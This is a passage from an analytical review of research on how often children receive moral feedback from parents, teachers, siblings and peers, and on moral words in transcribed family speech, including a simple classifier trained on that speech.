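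The reasoning score doesn't measure induction very well either. Essler and Paulus grouped the mothers' remarks by which ones tended to go together. This put "That hurts!" among the directive remarks, with "No!" and "Give that back!", and put "You are not allowed to do that!" under reasoning, with questions about the child's motive and how the victim felt. On Hoffman's theory, "That hurts!" is the clearest example of induction in the questionnaire, but it counts toward the directive score, which also predicted sharing.

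### Does the discipline shape the child, or the child the discipline?

Even a strong correlation between parents' reasoning and children's behavior would not show which causes which. A child who hits a lot and ignores explanations wears his parents down, and they come to use more force and fewer reasons, while a calm, talkative child invites conversation. A researcher who measured both families once would find that reasons go with good behavior, even if reasons had no effect. Parents and children also share genes, so an even-tempered mother who explains things may have an even-tempered child whether or not her explanations make a difference.

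Essler and Paulus's own data suggest that children affect how their mothers discipline them. Only the child's age predicted how much a mother reasoned with the child. Her interest in the child's mind, how moral a person she considered herself and how much she valued social conformity did not, though mothers who valued conformity more reacted with more anger and other negative emotion.

Essler and Paulus measured behavior later than discipline, which is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it seems. A child who is aggressive in the spring is likely to be aggressive in the autumn. If his aggression in the spring had already discouraged his mother from reasoning with him, how much she reasoned would predict his behavior in the autumn without having caused it. Researchers usually address this by measuring the child's behavior in both rounds and testing whether reasoning predicts the change,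 but Essler and Paulus measured aggression and prosocial behavior only in the second.

They also have evidence about what happened within minutes of a transgression. Differences in age are a less likely explanation here, since they took age into account. When a mother reasoned, the odds that the child judged his own act negatively, tried to make amends or offered an excuse were about 2.7 times as high. The odds of crying were about twice as high after physical intervention, three times as high after the mother took an object away, and 3.6 times as high after a reprimand. This is roughly what Hoffman would expect, with reasons drawing the child's attention to what he did and force drawing it to his own distress.

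But the category for reasoning here also included directions and commands, and a child who says "he started it" counts as offering an excuse. Mothers may also react differently depending on the situation. A mother may explain if her son already looks sorry, but she is more likely to grab him if he has just made another child bleed, and he would probably have cried even if she hadn't.

A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by teaching a random half of a group of parents to explain harm to their children. Observers who didn't know which parents had been taught could then watch each child with a younger sibling and no adult in sight, the situation Hoffman cares about.

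## Approval and disapproval from teachers

Dahl and Bailey counted corrections only up to about the second birthday. For school-age children, teachers' remarks are the easiest adult feedback to count, because an observer can sit in the classroom and tally them. Researchers have done this since the 1970s, mostly to study how teachers keep order, so they sorted remarks into approval and disapproval without asking whether a remark was about right and wrong.

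*Natural rates of teacher approval and disapproval in the classroom* (White, 1975) reported sixteen observational studies covering grades 1 to 12, roughly ages 6 to 18. Observers counted only what teachers said aloud. Approval meant praise or encouragement, and disapproval meant criticism, reproach or telling a pupil to change what he was doing. Approval dropped sharply after second grade, and in every later grade teachers disapproved more often than they approved.

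Beaudoin (2019), in *Middle School and High School Teachers' Actual and Perceived Use of Praise*, reports hourly rates that later researchers calculated from White's data. Teachers of grades 1 and 2 approved 43.7 times an hour and disapproved 33.2 times. In high school, both rates were less than half as high, at 8.4 and 15.0.

Two smaller studies from the 1970s found, as White had, that teachers of older pupils mostly disapprove. Heller and White observed ten teachers of grades 7 to 9 and found that pupils who read below their grade level heard 38.1 reprimands an hour, while better readers heard 24.3. Thomas and colleagues observed ten teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in New Zealand and found almost three disapprovals for every approval.

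### The reversal in 1985

Nafpaktitis, Mayer and Butterworth (1985), in *Natural Rates of Teacher Approval and Disapproval*, found that teachers in 84 intermediate-school classrooms in Los Angeles approved about three times as often as they disapproved. Some of that approval went to pupils while they were off task, and classes where this happened more often spent less time working. Pupils in those classes might reasonably have concluded that the teacher didn't mind them being off task.

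The reversal could mean that teachers had changed or that researchers were counting different things. Nafpaktitis and colleagues included smiles and frowns, which White had left out. But in 1987 Wyatt and Hawkins used a modified version of White's recording sheet and also found more approval than disapproval. They recorded approval about as often as White had (23 times an hour against 25) but disapproval much less often (17 against 28). A looser definition of praise can't explain the drop in disapproval, so either teachers were reprimanding less or the two groups of schools were different to begin with.

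Later counts show no consistent trend. Harrop and Swinson (2000), in *Natural rates of approval and disapproval*, describe a shift toward approval in the British studies of the late 1980s, and their own recordings fit it. But Güner Yıldız and Sazak Pınar (2014), in *Examining Approval and Disapproval Behaviors of Teachers Working in Inclusive Classrooms*, filmed 45 teachers in Ankara and found more than three disapprovals for each approval. Drake and Nelson (2021), in *Natural Rates of Teacher Praise in the Classroom*, reviewed 14 studies published after 2004 and found that some reported more praise than reprimands and others reported more reprimands. Rates of general praise, such as "good job", ranged from about 2 to about 68 an hour.

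The table converts the rates to remarks per hour for a whole class. Most of the figures come from a review of these studies by Sulla, in *The Effect of Teacher Approval on Students Social and Academic Behaviour*.

| Study | Classes | Approvals per hour | Disapprovals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | US, grades 1 to 12 | 25 | 28 |
| Heller and White | US, grades 7 to 9 | 17 | 31 |
| Thomas and colleagues | New Zealand, ages 11 to 13 | 12 | 35 |
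| Nafpaktitis and colleagues | US, grades 6 to 9 | 54 | 17 |
| Harrop and Swinson | UK, ages 5 to 16 | 78 | 35 |
| Güner Yıldız and Sazak Pınar | Turkey, grades 1 to 5 | 25 | 85 |
| Beaudoin | US, middle and high school | 10 | 12 |

Sulla gives two approval rates for the study by Nafpaktitis and colleagues, 0.90 a minute in his summary table and 1.3 in his text. The table above uses 0.90, which Güner Yıldız and Sazak Pınar also report.

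### Why the rates differ

Researchers disagree about what counts as praise. Beaudoin counted "great job" when a pupil solved a maths problem, but not "yes" or "you are right". A teacher who checks answers around the room may say "yes" thirty times in a lesson, so a researcher who counted each "yes" as praise would report a far higher rate.

The amount of approval recorded also depends on the method. Harrop and Swinson gave teachers radio microphones and recorded about twice as much approval in secondary schools as Wheldall, Houghton and Merrett had reported in *Natural rates of teacher approval and disapproval in British secondary school classrooms* (1989), but a similar rate of disapproval. This may be because teachers reprimand across the room but praise quietly at a pupil's desk, where an observer can't hear. Other researchers divide the lesson into short intervals and note only whether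 a teacher praised anyone during each one, so two quick remarks in the same interval count as one.

The classroom activity being observed also affects the count. Beaudoin observed only lessons with at least 20 minutes of lecturing and excluded physical education and band practice. The Turkish recordings ran from the fifth to the twenty-fifth minute of the lesson. Neither study covered the times when pupils line up, change rooms or put things away.

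Teachers vary widely in how often they disapprove. One teacher in Ankara disapproved 119 times in 20 minutes and another did so once. Beaudoin left out a 67th teacher, who reprimanded her class 87 times in 20 minutes, because the questionnaire on which teachers estimated their own rates only went up to 20. Including her would raise the average by nearly a third, from 12.1 reprimands an hour to about 15.8.

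### From the class to the pupil

These rates are per teacher, and each teacher divides her attention among many pupils. Hayn (2018), in *An Examination of Teachers' Natural Praise-to-Reprimand Ratios and Teachers' Perceptions of Self-Efficacy*, reports that American middle- and high-school teachers gave 11.7 praises and 10.4 reprimands an hour, or 22.1 remarks in all. If 25 pupils shared these equally, each would receive about 0.9 an hour, or roughly 900 in a school year of 1,000 hours. A pupil who attended to every remark would hear about 22,000 a year, and children can also learn from feedback given to others.

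Hayn's separate figures for middle and high schools contain an error. She gives 14.5 reprimands an hour for middle schools and 11.5 for high schools, but both are above the overall average of 10.4. She also reports that high-school teachers gave 7.0 praises an hour and 1.4 praises per reprimand, but 7.0 praises to 11.5 reprimands is a ratio of 0.6 to 1. Swapping the two high-school numbers would make the ratio 1.6 to 1, which still doesn't match.

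Beaudoin's numbers are a safer basis for the calculation. Her observers recorded 230 praises and 266 reprimands in 22 hours, which comes to 22.5 remarks an hour and again about 0.9 for each of 25 pupils. The two results aren't fully independent, since the same professor supervised both theses and Beaudoin reused data from an earlier study. British rates are much higher. Harrop and Swinson's 113 remarks an hour would give each pupil about 4.5 an hour, or 4,500 a year.

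Dividing by 25 assumes that teachers speak to one pupil at a time. Suppose instead that a teacher makes $R$ remarks an hour to a class of $N$ pupils and addresses a share $g$ of them to everyone. Each pupil then receives, on average,

$$r = R\left(\frac{1-g}{N}+g\right)$$

remarks an hour. If only one remark in ten is for the whole class, Hayn's 22.1 remarks come to about 3.0 per pupil instead of 0.9. Riedesel (2019), in *Middle and High School Teachers' Praise and Reprimand Delivery*, sorted teachers' remarks by audience and found no reliable difference between the number of mild reprimands they gave to individuals and to groups of seven or more. Group remarks therefore can't be negligible. Still, "You're all too loud" is not feedback on her own conduct for a girl who has been reading silently.

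Teachers also direct more individual remarks at some pupils than at others. Sulla describes a small Australian study in which Russell and Lin compared the ten worst-behaved and ten best-behaved pupils in one class. The teacher gave more attention to the worst-behaved group, both when they misbehaved and when they behaved well. Moore Partin (2010), in *An Analysis of Teachers' Use of Praise and Reprimands*, observed individual pupils with problem behaviour and found that how much praise and reprimand they received varied widely.

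If five pupils in Hayn's average class receive half of the 10.4 reprimands, each of them gets about one an hour, or 1,000 a year, while each of the other twenty gets about 260 a year. A few especially quiet pupils may go for weeks without a reprimand. If they still learn the rules, they learn them mostly in other ways.

Researchers could avoid the division by following individual children. In the trial reported in *Effect of transporting an evidence-based, violence prevention intervention to Jamaican preschools*, observers did this with three children per class, counting the praise, critical comments and commands the teacher directed at each child. They watched each child for one hour, spread over four days, which is enough to compare groups of children but not to describe one child. At 0.9 remarks an hour, an observer would record nothing for about four children in ten, even if every child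 received remarks at the same average rate.

### Schoolwork, order and conduct toward others

Teachers' approval is mostly for schoolwork. Several British studies separate remarks about work from remarks about behaviour, and the next table shows both as hourly rates for a class. The percentages come from Sulla's review. Merrett and Wheldall observed 128 primary and middle-school teachers in the 1980s, and Apter and colleagues observed 141 primary lessons for a study published in 2010.

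| Study | Work, approval | Work, disapproval | Behaviour, approval | Behaviour, disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrett and Wheldall | 62 | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| Wheldall and colleagues | 32 | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| Harrop and Swinson | 72 | 14 | 3 | 21 |
| Apter and colleagues | 31 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

Teachers in all four studies mostly approved of work and mostly disapproved of behaviour. White found a more extreme version of this pattern. In four of her sixteen studies, observers heard no approval of good behaviour in a combined 42 hours. The one exception in Sulla's review was St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic, where teachers approved of behaviour more often than they disapproved of it.

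Sulla attributes the imbalance to what teachers get from reprimanding and praising. If a teacher tells a boy to sit down, he usually does, and her relief makes her more likely to reprimand again. If she praises him for sitting, she sees no change, because he was already sitting. Sulla adds that some pupils want attention so badly that a reprimand encourages them. Counting reprimands therefore doesn't measure how often children learned to stop.

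Not all remarks about behaviour are moral feedback. The form that Güner Yıldız and Sazak Pınar used lists disapproving remarks typical of Turkish teachers, such as "shut up", "sit down" and "why didn't you bring your notebook". Almost all of the listed remarks are about noise, movement and equipment. Most are conventional rather than moral by Turiel's test, since talking during a lesson is fine if the teacher allows it.

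The researchers count remarks about how a pupil treats someone else together with remarks about other behaviour. Sulla's guide for observers puts "Thanks Darren for helping Paul with his spellings" in the same category as praise for a class that chatted less than usual. Beaudoin lists "That is not how we treat our friends" as a mild reprimand, alongside "Not now". Some remarks are of both kinds, such as telling John to stop leaning back on his chair and interfering with Phillip. A reprimand for copying a classmate's answers is also moral feedback, but an observer might well record it as feedback on schoolwork.

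None of these researchers counted remarks about conduct toward others separately, so the moral share is unknown, but the behaviour columns give a rough upper limit. In the four British studies, teachers made between 24 and 42 remarks about behaviour an hour, or about 1.0 to 1.7 for each pupil in a class of 25. If one in ten of these, which is a guess, was about how a pupil had treated somebody, each pupil would get about 0.10 to 0.17 moral remarks an hour, or 100 to 170 in a school year. This hourly rate is at most a quarter of the rate at which Dahl's mothers stepped in over harm. At one in fifty, a pupil would get 20 to 35 moral remarks a year.

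Beaudoin's observers wrote down each praise and reprimand word for word, so a researcher with their notes could get the missing number fairly easily by counting how many of the 496 remarks concerned another person. The count would still cover only lessons, in which pupils spend most of their time sitting and listening. Children have more chances to shove, exclude or share with one another at break and at lunch, when the nearest person to react is usually another child.

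## Reactions from siblings and other children

Suppose five-year-old Leo pulls a truck out of Ada's hands at break while the teacher is across the yard. Ada may cry, shout "I had it first!", snatch the truck back, hit him, or go off to play with someone else. A boy nearby may tell Leo to give it back, or run to fetch the teacher. All of these reactions are moral feedback, but an observer who counted only the teacher's remarks would miss them.

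What a child learns from taking a toy depends on how the other child reacts. If Leo takes a truck from Ada and she says "I had it first!", she gives him a reason. If she cries, she doesn't give a reason, but the crying starts a second after he takes the truck and comes from the child he took it from, so he has fewer explanations to rule out than after a bare "no" from an adult. If she slaps him, he may learn little except that she hits. If she walks away, he keeps the truck and may conclude that taking it worked.

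Ada's crying doesn't reliably show that Leo did something wrong, because she would probably cry just as hard if the truck were his and he was taking it back. A child who took all crying as proof of wrongdoing would learn some false rules, such as that he must give up his own toys whenever somebody screams for them.

### How often siblings quarrel, and over what

Young siblings quarrel far more often than parents correct harm. Kramer (2010), in *The Essential Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships*, cites a study by Michal Perlman and Hildy Ross in which children aged 2 to 4 had 7.65 disputes an hour, averaging 10.7 moves each, or about 82 moves an hour. The mothers in Dahl's study stepped in over harm 0.67 times an hour.

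The textbook chapter *Sibling Relationships* cites a 1987 study by Dunn and Munn, which found that over half of sibling conflicts in early childhood are about property. Taking another child's toy wrongs that child, so many of these disputes contain moral feedback for at least one of the children. If half of the 7.65 disputes an hour are about property, and each child provokes half of those, each child hears a sibling object to a grab or something similar about 1.9 times an hour. That is nearly three times the rate at which the mothers in Dahl's study corrected harm. This rough estimate covers only the hours siblings spend together and treats every objection as fair.

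Kramer adds that siblings aged 3 to 9 fight at comparable rates, but the study she cites for this, an earlier one of her own, found fewer than half as many conflicts. In *Parental Responses to Sibling Conflict*, Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) hid microphones in suspenders that the children of 88 families wore at home before dinner, when children are often tired and hungry. The mother listened over a speaker in another room for one 45-minute session and the father for another. The siblings averaged 2.4 conflicts in the mothers' sessions and 2.65 in the fathers', or 3.2 to 3.5 an hour. The study's definition of conflict may explain part of the gap, because it required at least three turns. An exchange that ended after "Give it!" and "No!" would not have counted.

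Kramer and colleagues counted only about one physical fight every four to six hours in these recordings. They worked from audio and classed a conflict as physical only when a child said something like "Mom, Brian just hit me!", so they would have missed a shove that nobody mentioned. In the studies that Hay and colleagues pooled, where observers could see the children, toddlers hit or pushed another child 1.6 times an hour.

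### Who responds in a preschool

*Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) reported on transgressions among 3- to 5-year-olds at four preschools in the Santa Cruz area of California. An observer described each event into a tape recorder and noted on a checklist who responded and how. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis later sorted the 98 events into 48 moral transgressions and 50 conventional ones, such as jumping rope indoors.

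Children responded to 82.5 percent of the moral events, almost always as the victim. Adults responded to 37.5 percent, excluding a Montessori school where the teachers responded to none. By contrast, only adults responded to 46 of the 50 conventional events. Children responded to the other four, in three cases copying what an adult had done.

About two thirds of the children's responses to moral events were emotional, such as crying or giving an angry command. A third were physical, such as hitting the transgressor, and 36 percent expressed an injury or loss. When adults did respond, 54 percent of their responses explained the act in terms of the other child's injury or loss, and in 39 percent they tried to get the victim to tell the transgressor how he or she felt. The adult percentages come from only about fifteen events, so one or two more cases could have changed them noticeably.

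Nucci and Turiel found that the adults were no more forceful about moral transgressions than about conventional ones (average intensity ratings of 1.42 and 1.45). The mothers in Dahl's study, by contrast, insisted harder over harm. A child at one of these preschools could have learned a lot about which rules were moral from who objected, but not from how cross the teacher was. When a child objected, the act was moral about nine times in ten, and when only an adult did, it was conventional more than eight times in ten. Who objected was therefore a much stronger clue than a direct command from one of the mothers in Dahl's study.

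That comparison probably overstates how often preschoolers get a reaction. Nucci and Turiel's figures imply that somebody responded to every moral event: only a child in 62.5 percent of cases, only an adult in 17.5 percent, and both in 20 percent. This seems unlikely. Observers in a busy room probably noticed a shove because someone yelled. They spent three hours at each school and recorded about four moral events an hour among all the children there. At the rate found in the pooled toddler studies, ten toddlers would hit, push or tug at toys 49 times an hour between them. Preschoolers are older and a tug at a toy is often trivial, but the observers probably still missed most of what happened, especially acts that drew no reaction.

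The sorting could also have exaggerated the pattern. The judge worked from the observer's descriptions and classed an event as moral if it resulted in injury, loss or some other injustice. Such a result would have been easier to recognize when the description mentioned a crying child.

The second researcher asked children who had just witnessed an event whether the act would be wrong without a rule, which is Turiel's test. Their answers matched the judge's classification in 43 of 46 cases. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978) reports 83 percent agreement across all ten preschools in the full study. So most of these children could tell the two kinds of transgression apart. Nucci and Turiel think victims' reactions make this possible, since a transgressor can see that someone has lost a toy or got hurt. Their observations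 fit that view but don't rule out that the children had already learned the difference at home.

### Telling an adult

Children tell adults about some of the wrong things other children do. In *Children's Reporting of Peers' Behaviour*, Ingram (2009) observed two preschools in Belfast and recorded how 3- and 4-year-olds talked to others about what their peers had done. The children were biased toward reporting bad behaviour, but they usually told the truth, and staff rarely ignored them.

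A child who tells on Leo therefore exposes him to a second reaction, from an adult he can't overpower. His chance of getting away with it also depends less on whether a teacher was looking. But the children in Ingram's study were more likely to report acts done to them, so the child who told was usually the victim. A wrong done to a child who can't yet explain what happened, or doesn't dare to, could easily go unreported.

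Ingram expected that children report bad acts because such acts are easy to remember, but two experiments in which children recalled stories did not support this. He concludes that children report strategically, from both selfish and group-minded motives. This makes telling less reliable as moral feedback. Leo may notice that Ada tells on him only when she wants something, and learn to keep her happy.

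### Correcting other children

Children also object to acts that don't affect them. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norm violations* (Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 3-year-olds protested harmful acts equally strongly whether the culprit belonged to their own group or another. When someone broke the rules of a simple game, they protested more if the culprit was from their own group. The children seem to have expected everyone to avoid harm, but only their own group to follow the rules of the game.

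The widest test of this behaviour used a game in which breaking the rules harmed no one. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, taught 376 children aged 5 to 8 to sort wooden blocks. Half learned to sort by colour and half by shape. The children came from eight societies, including the cities of Leipzig and Pune, Samburu herders in Kenya, and the Haiǁom of Namibia, who were hunter-gatherers until recently. Each observer first watched a partner who had learned the same rule, then one who had learned the other rule and so seemed to be playing wrongly.

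Across the eight societies, observers intervened about 3.5 times as often when the partner seemed to be breaking the rule. The Haiǁom children intervened most and the Leipzig children least. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the Haiǁom children to intervene least, because hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian and tolerant of children who don't comply. In the five rural societies, children mostly gave orders, such as "Don't do it", whereas in the three cities they mentioned the rule about as often as they gave orders.

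The corrections led only 20 of the 188 players to switch to the observer's rule. Those 20 had faced an average of 22.3 interventions, compared with 8.8 for the players who didn't switch. It took many corrections to change how a child sorted blocks, which hardly matters to anyone, and it may take more to change the behavior of a child who badly wants a toy truck.

The players had also done nothing wrong, because each was following the rule an adult had taught. The observers' objections were sincere, but to the players they were mistaken. Children who learn different rules at home will meet the same kind of objection at school, and may conclude that other children can be wrong about the rules.

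Nucci and Turiel's preschoolers almost never responded to conventional transgressions, which seems to conflict with these results. But the children in the sorting game were older, had just learned the rule, and had nothing to do but watch somebody apparently break it, with no teacher to step in. Preschoolers who see someone jumping rope indoors have other things to do and can leave it to the teacher.

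Correcting somebody else might teach the corrector more than the person being corrected. If Leo tells another boy, "You have to give it back, she had it first", he has to recognise the wrong, put the rule into words and apply it where he has nothing to gain. He may find it harder afterwards to pretend he doesn't know the rule. Counting only the feedback Leo received would leave this practice out. Kanngiesser and colleagues did not test whether children who corrected others later followed the rule better themselves.

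### When grabbing works

A child who takes another child's toy truck usually has the truck to play with, even if the other child cries. If he keeps it, he learns that grabbing works. Kramer and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Ross and others of 4-year-olds with 2-year-old siblings, which found that when parents stayed out of a conflict, the children broke rules of fairness and the older child dominated the younger.

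In the families Kramer and colleagues recorded, mothers did not step in during about 45 percent of conflicts and fathers during about 56 percent, even though they could hear them over the speaker. If parents who step in always return the toy, and the bigger child wins whenever they don't, then a bigger child who grabs a toy keeps it about half the time. That may be often enough to make grabbing worthwhile to a child who would otherwise have no toy. Real parents sometimes side with the wrong child and older siblings sometimes give in, so the true share could be higher or lower. Kramer and colleagues recorded how long each conflict lasted and what the parent did, but not who ended up with the toy, so this guess can't be checked against their data.

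Children rarely make up for a wrong during the quarrel itself. Kramer reports that among siblings aged 2 to 8, fewer than 5 percent of moves in a conflict expressed concern, comfort or an apology. Many of the other moves are hard to interpret as feedback about right and wrong. In *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, Hay and colleagues note that toddlers often respond to provocation with force. The child who provoked the blow may not connect it with what he did, and may hit back because he feels wronged.

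Martin (1997), in *Young Children's Aggression and Self-Assertion During Sibling Conflict*, studied 40 pairs of siblings at home when they were about two and a half and four and a half, and again about two years later. Boys became less physically aggressive over time. If children learned only from whether force succeeded, it should have become more common with practice, at least among those big enough to win. Parents had prohibited boys' physical fighting more than girls', which seemed to contribute to the lower levels among the older boys at six. Girls who fought were more likely to get no response at all.

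Parents and staff can also make the victim's reaction easier to understand. Kyratzis and Köymen (2020), in *Morality-in-interaction*, analysed videos from two daycare centres where the staff encouraged children aged 12 to 30 months to use words when another child hurt them. In one dispute a caregiver asked, "Are you saying 'no don't stand on me'?" The toddlers reused such sentences themselves. When a two-year-old says "don't stand on me" instead of just screaming, the other child can learn why she is upset.

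## Moral words in the speech children hear

Prohibitions were only a small part of what the mothers in Bailey's study said to their children. Some of the rest, such as a question about why the bear in a story hit his friend, could teach a child about right and wrong without being a response to anything the child did.

In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (2024), Ramezani, Liu and colleagues searched for moral words in CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. They used 626,407 utterances by caregivers and 384,695 by children, mostly from families with a child aged 1 to 6.

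### Finding the moral sentences

The search began with a dictionary of about 2,000 English moral words. The dictionary is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on five intuitive concerns, each with a good and a bad side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, and purity and degradation. For example, "hurt" belongs to harm and "police" belongs to authority.

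A dictionary search alone also returns sentences with no moral meaning, because a word like "fair" can mean "just" or "carnival". Ramezani and colleagues therefore used software to group the sentences containing dictionary words into 103 clusters of similar meaning. They chose up to 20 sentences from each cluster, 1,371 in all, and asked people whether each had been spoken in a moral context and which concern it expressed. About seven people judged each sentence. It counted as moral if at least 75 percent of them said so, or if more than half did and they chose the same concern as the dictionary.

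The software then labelled each of the other sentences using three votes, one from the sentence's cluster and two from the judged sentences closest to it in meaning.

The people who labeled the sentences often disagreed. *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports an agreement score of 0.25, far below the 0.90 that Dahl's coders reached on a similar scale. The labelers judged each sentence alone, without film or a mother's explanation. Taking the majority label from seven people makes the labels steadier, but it can't supply the missing context.

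The judges also used "moral" more broadly than Turiel does. They counted "keep your mouth shut when you have food in it" as moral, under degradation, though by Turiel's test it is a matter of table manners. One of the study's examples of talk about caring is "help me", which a toddler might say when he can't open a jar.

### What families talk about

Care and harm dominated the moral talk of both children and caregivers, and made up more than 95 percent of children's moral language at age 1. Fairness and cheating rose gradually to over 10 percent by age 6, and authority reached 5 percent by age 5. Loyalty never passed 2 percent. Purity stayed under 1 percent, and its words were almost entirely religious, such as "church" and "praying".

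Caregivers talked more about fairness, and children talked more about cheating. Children also said "it's not fair" more often than they called anything fair, as one would expect if they bring up fairness when they think they have lost out. Caregivers talked much more than children about dirt and disgust. They also said "should" and "must" far more often, though they used these words in non-moral sentences too.

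The dictionary missed some of this talk. Ramezani and colleagues used the same judged sentences to label utterances that contained no dictionary word. With these labels included, fairness and authority were more prominent in caregivers' speech. One caregiver told a child "sweetheart one's enough", which is about a fair share but contains no moral word. Another said "Yes, you are going", which the software classed as authority.

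Claims to property were also common. Words such as "mine" and "yours" peaked in children's speech at age 2, and moral uses of these words peaked at 3. This fits the earlier finding that young siblings quarrel mostly about possessions.

### Moral sentences per day

About 31,000 of the 1,011,102 utterances (3.1 percent) contained a word from the moral dictionary. The software labelled another 200,000 as moral although they contained no such word. Including these would raise the share to about 23 percent.

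Turning a share of speech into a daily number requires an estimate of how much adults say to a child. The mothers in Bailey's study issued six prohibitions an hour. If those were 3 percent of their remarks, they made about 200 remarks an hour, or 2,000 over ten waking hours. The true number is probably lower, because a mother at home with a toddler and a visiting researcher is likely to talk more than she would while cooking or driving, so the table also shows half that amount.

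| What counts as moral | Share of utterances | Per day, at 2,000 remarks | Per day, at 1,000 remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a word from the dictionary | 3.1% | 61 | 31 |
| The same, plus other sentences the software labelled moral | 22.8% | 457 | 228 |

The first row is the safer estimate. People had judged only sentences with dictionary words, so the second row relies on software to extend their judgments to a different kind of sentence. Ramezani and colleagues advise caution about that result.

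The estimate of 30 to 60 a day is rough. The 31,000 sentences include non-moral uses such as "science fair", which the later steps removed, and they leave out moral remarks made in ordinary words like "stop". They also mix children's speech with caregivers'. Even if caregivers had said all of them, they would make up only 4.9 percent of caregiver speech, or 99 a day at the higher rate of talk. Ramezani and colleagues also describe the utterances as unique. If they dropped repeats, a mother who says "be nice to your brother" every afternoon may have added only one sentence to the count.

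At Dahl's rate of 0.67 an hour, a mother steps in over harm about seven times in a ten-hour day. A child therefore hears moral words perhaps four to nine times as often as the mother corrects a harmful act. The children in Bailey's and Dahl's studies were under two, and the ratio could be quite different for a five-year-old.

### Moral words without a verdict

Most of these sentences probably don't tell the child that he did something right or wrong. The study prints ten sample caregiver sentences, one for each side of the five concerns. Four are about the listener's own conduct: "you wouldn't hurt Adam would you", "go out and tell your father you're sorry", "why do you choose to be disobedient" and "are you being honest with me". The other six include "they did steal the honey" and "we must rescue him". Ramezani and colleagues chose the ten because the judges agreed about them, so four in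 ten isn't an estimate for the whole archive. But the examples do show why counting moral words doesn't measure how much moral feedback children receive.

Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched the CHILDES transcripts of two children between the ages of 2.5 and 5 for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 moral conversations with adults. Both children tended to talk about how other people behaved and what they were like, and mostly used the conversations to give or ask for reasons, express feelings, and approve or disapprove. Both were more often active than passive in these conversations.

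How often this happened depends on how many hours were recorded. If each child had been recorded for one hour a week, for example, 1,333 conversations would come to about five an hour. At that rate, with most of the conversations about somebody else, a child would get far more explanation and exposure than feedback.

Cole Wright and Bartsch also report that the two children differed substantively in their moral outlook. Two children are too few to show how much children vary in general, but the difference is a reason not to treat any daily average as a description of a typical child. The mothers in Bailey's study differed widely in how often they prohibited something, and there is no reason to think moral conversation varies less.

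Speech that doesn't judge behavior can still help children understand later moral feedback. Sam could learn from "That hurt her" only if he already knew the word "hurt", perhaps from talk about his own scraped knee. Nencheva, Tamir and Lew-Williams (2023), in *Caregiver speech predicts the emergence of children's emotion vocabulary*, found that caregivers tend to surround emotion words such as "happy" and "sad" with other words of the same tone. A toddler who hears a new word among "crying" and "poor thing" can guess that it means something bad. The evidence that this helps children learn the words is correlational, so a family's talkativeness might explain both the caregivers' speech pattern and the children's word learning.

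### What a simple classifier can learn from family talk

Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether these sentences contain enough information to recognise moral matters outside the family. They trained a simple classifier on CHILDES sentences labelled for whether they were moral and which concern they expressed. They then tested it on tweets, Reddit comments, and short statements of everyday social rules, which other researchers had asked people to label.

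The classifier works on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the vectors for "steal" and "rob" are close together. The input for each sentence is the average of its words' vectors, and the classifier learns which averages go with which label.

The researchers used two sets of vectors, one ready-made from large collections of adult text and one they computed from CHILDES alone. As a control, they trained the same classifier on random CHILDES sentences without dictionary words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for classifiers trained on the children's own sentences.

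| Test | Control | CHILDES sentences, vectors from adult text | CHILDES sentences, vectors from CHILDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: moral or not | 49.9 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Everyday rules: moral or not | 50.7 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| Reddit: moral or not | 49.6 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Tweets: which of ten labels | 10.0 | 30.1 | 13.1 |
| Everyday rules: which of ten labels | 10.0 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Reddit: which of five labels | 25.8 | 27.7 | 25.3 |

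Classifiers with vectors from adult text did better than the control on every test. Ramezani and colleagues conclude that a model can make moral inferences about new situations solely from conversations between young children and their caregivers. But those vectors already contain a good deal about how adults use words, learned from text that young children haven't read. Using vectors from CHILDES alone is the fairer test of that conclusion. With those, the classifier was right 53.5 percent of the time on tweets, where guessing would give 50, and on Reddit it did no better than the control at naming the moral concern.

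The control is also weak, because Ramezani and colleagues gave its sentences random moral labels, and a classifier can't learn anything from random labels, whatever the sentences are about. Beating this control shows that the real labels carried some signal, but not that the sentences with moral words are more informative than the rest of what families say.

The low scores don't prove that family talk contains little moral information, because the learner is crude. It averages word vectors, which discards word order, so it can't distinguish "Sam hit the baby" from "the baby hit Sam." The same kind of classifier, trained directly on the adult tweets and everyday rules with vectors from adult text, scored only 65 percent on the tweets and 61 percent on the rules when judging whether a sentence was moral. Family talk came within three points of those scores but fell well behind on the harder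 question of which concern a tweet expressed, at 30 percent against 61.

A child's task differs from the classifier's in two ways that matter for the sparse-signal premise. The classifier got a label with every training sentence, based on the judgments of adults who already knew what morality was, and a child gets no such labels. But a child can use tone, faces and what happens next to work out which remarks are moral, and the classifier couldn't because the transcripts leave those cues out.

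The classifier also only had to recognise what a sentence was about. It could correctly file "they did steal the honey" under cheating without being able to judge whether a hungry bear may take honey from bees. A child has to learn which acts are wrong and, by Hoffman's test, to care about it when nobody is watching. The classifier's results support only the modest conclusion that ordinary family talk carries some information about what counts as a moral matter, beyond the corrections in it.

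### Whose speech is in the archive

The families in CHILDES agreed to be recorded, usually at play or at a meal, when parent and child are already talking. Long silences and fights in the car are therefore underrepresented. The archive also contains laboratory sessions and clinical data (*UD-English-CHILDES*, 2025). A parent has less to forbid in a laboratory with a box of toys than in a kitchen.

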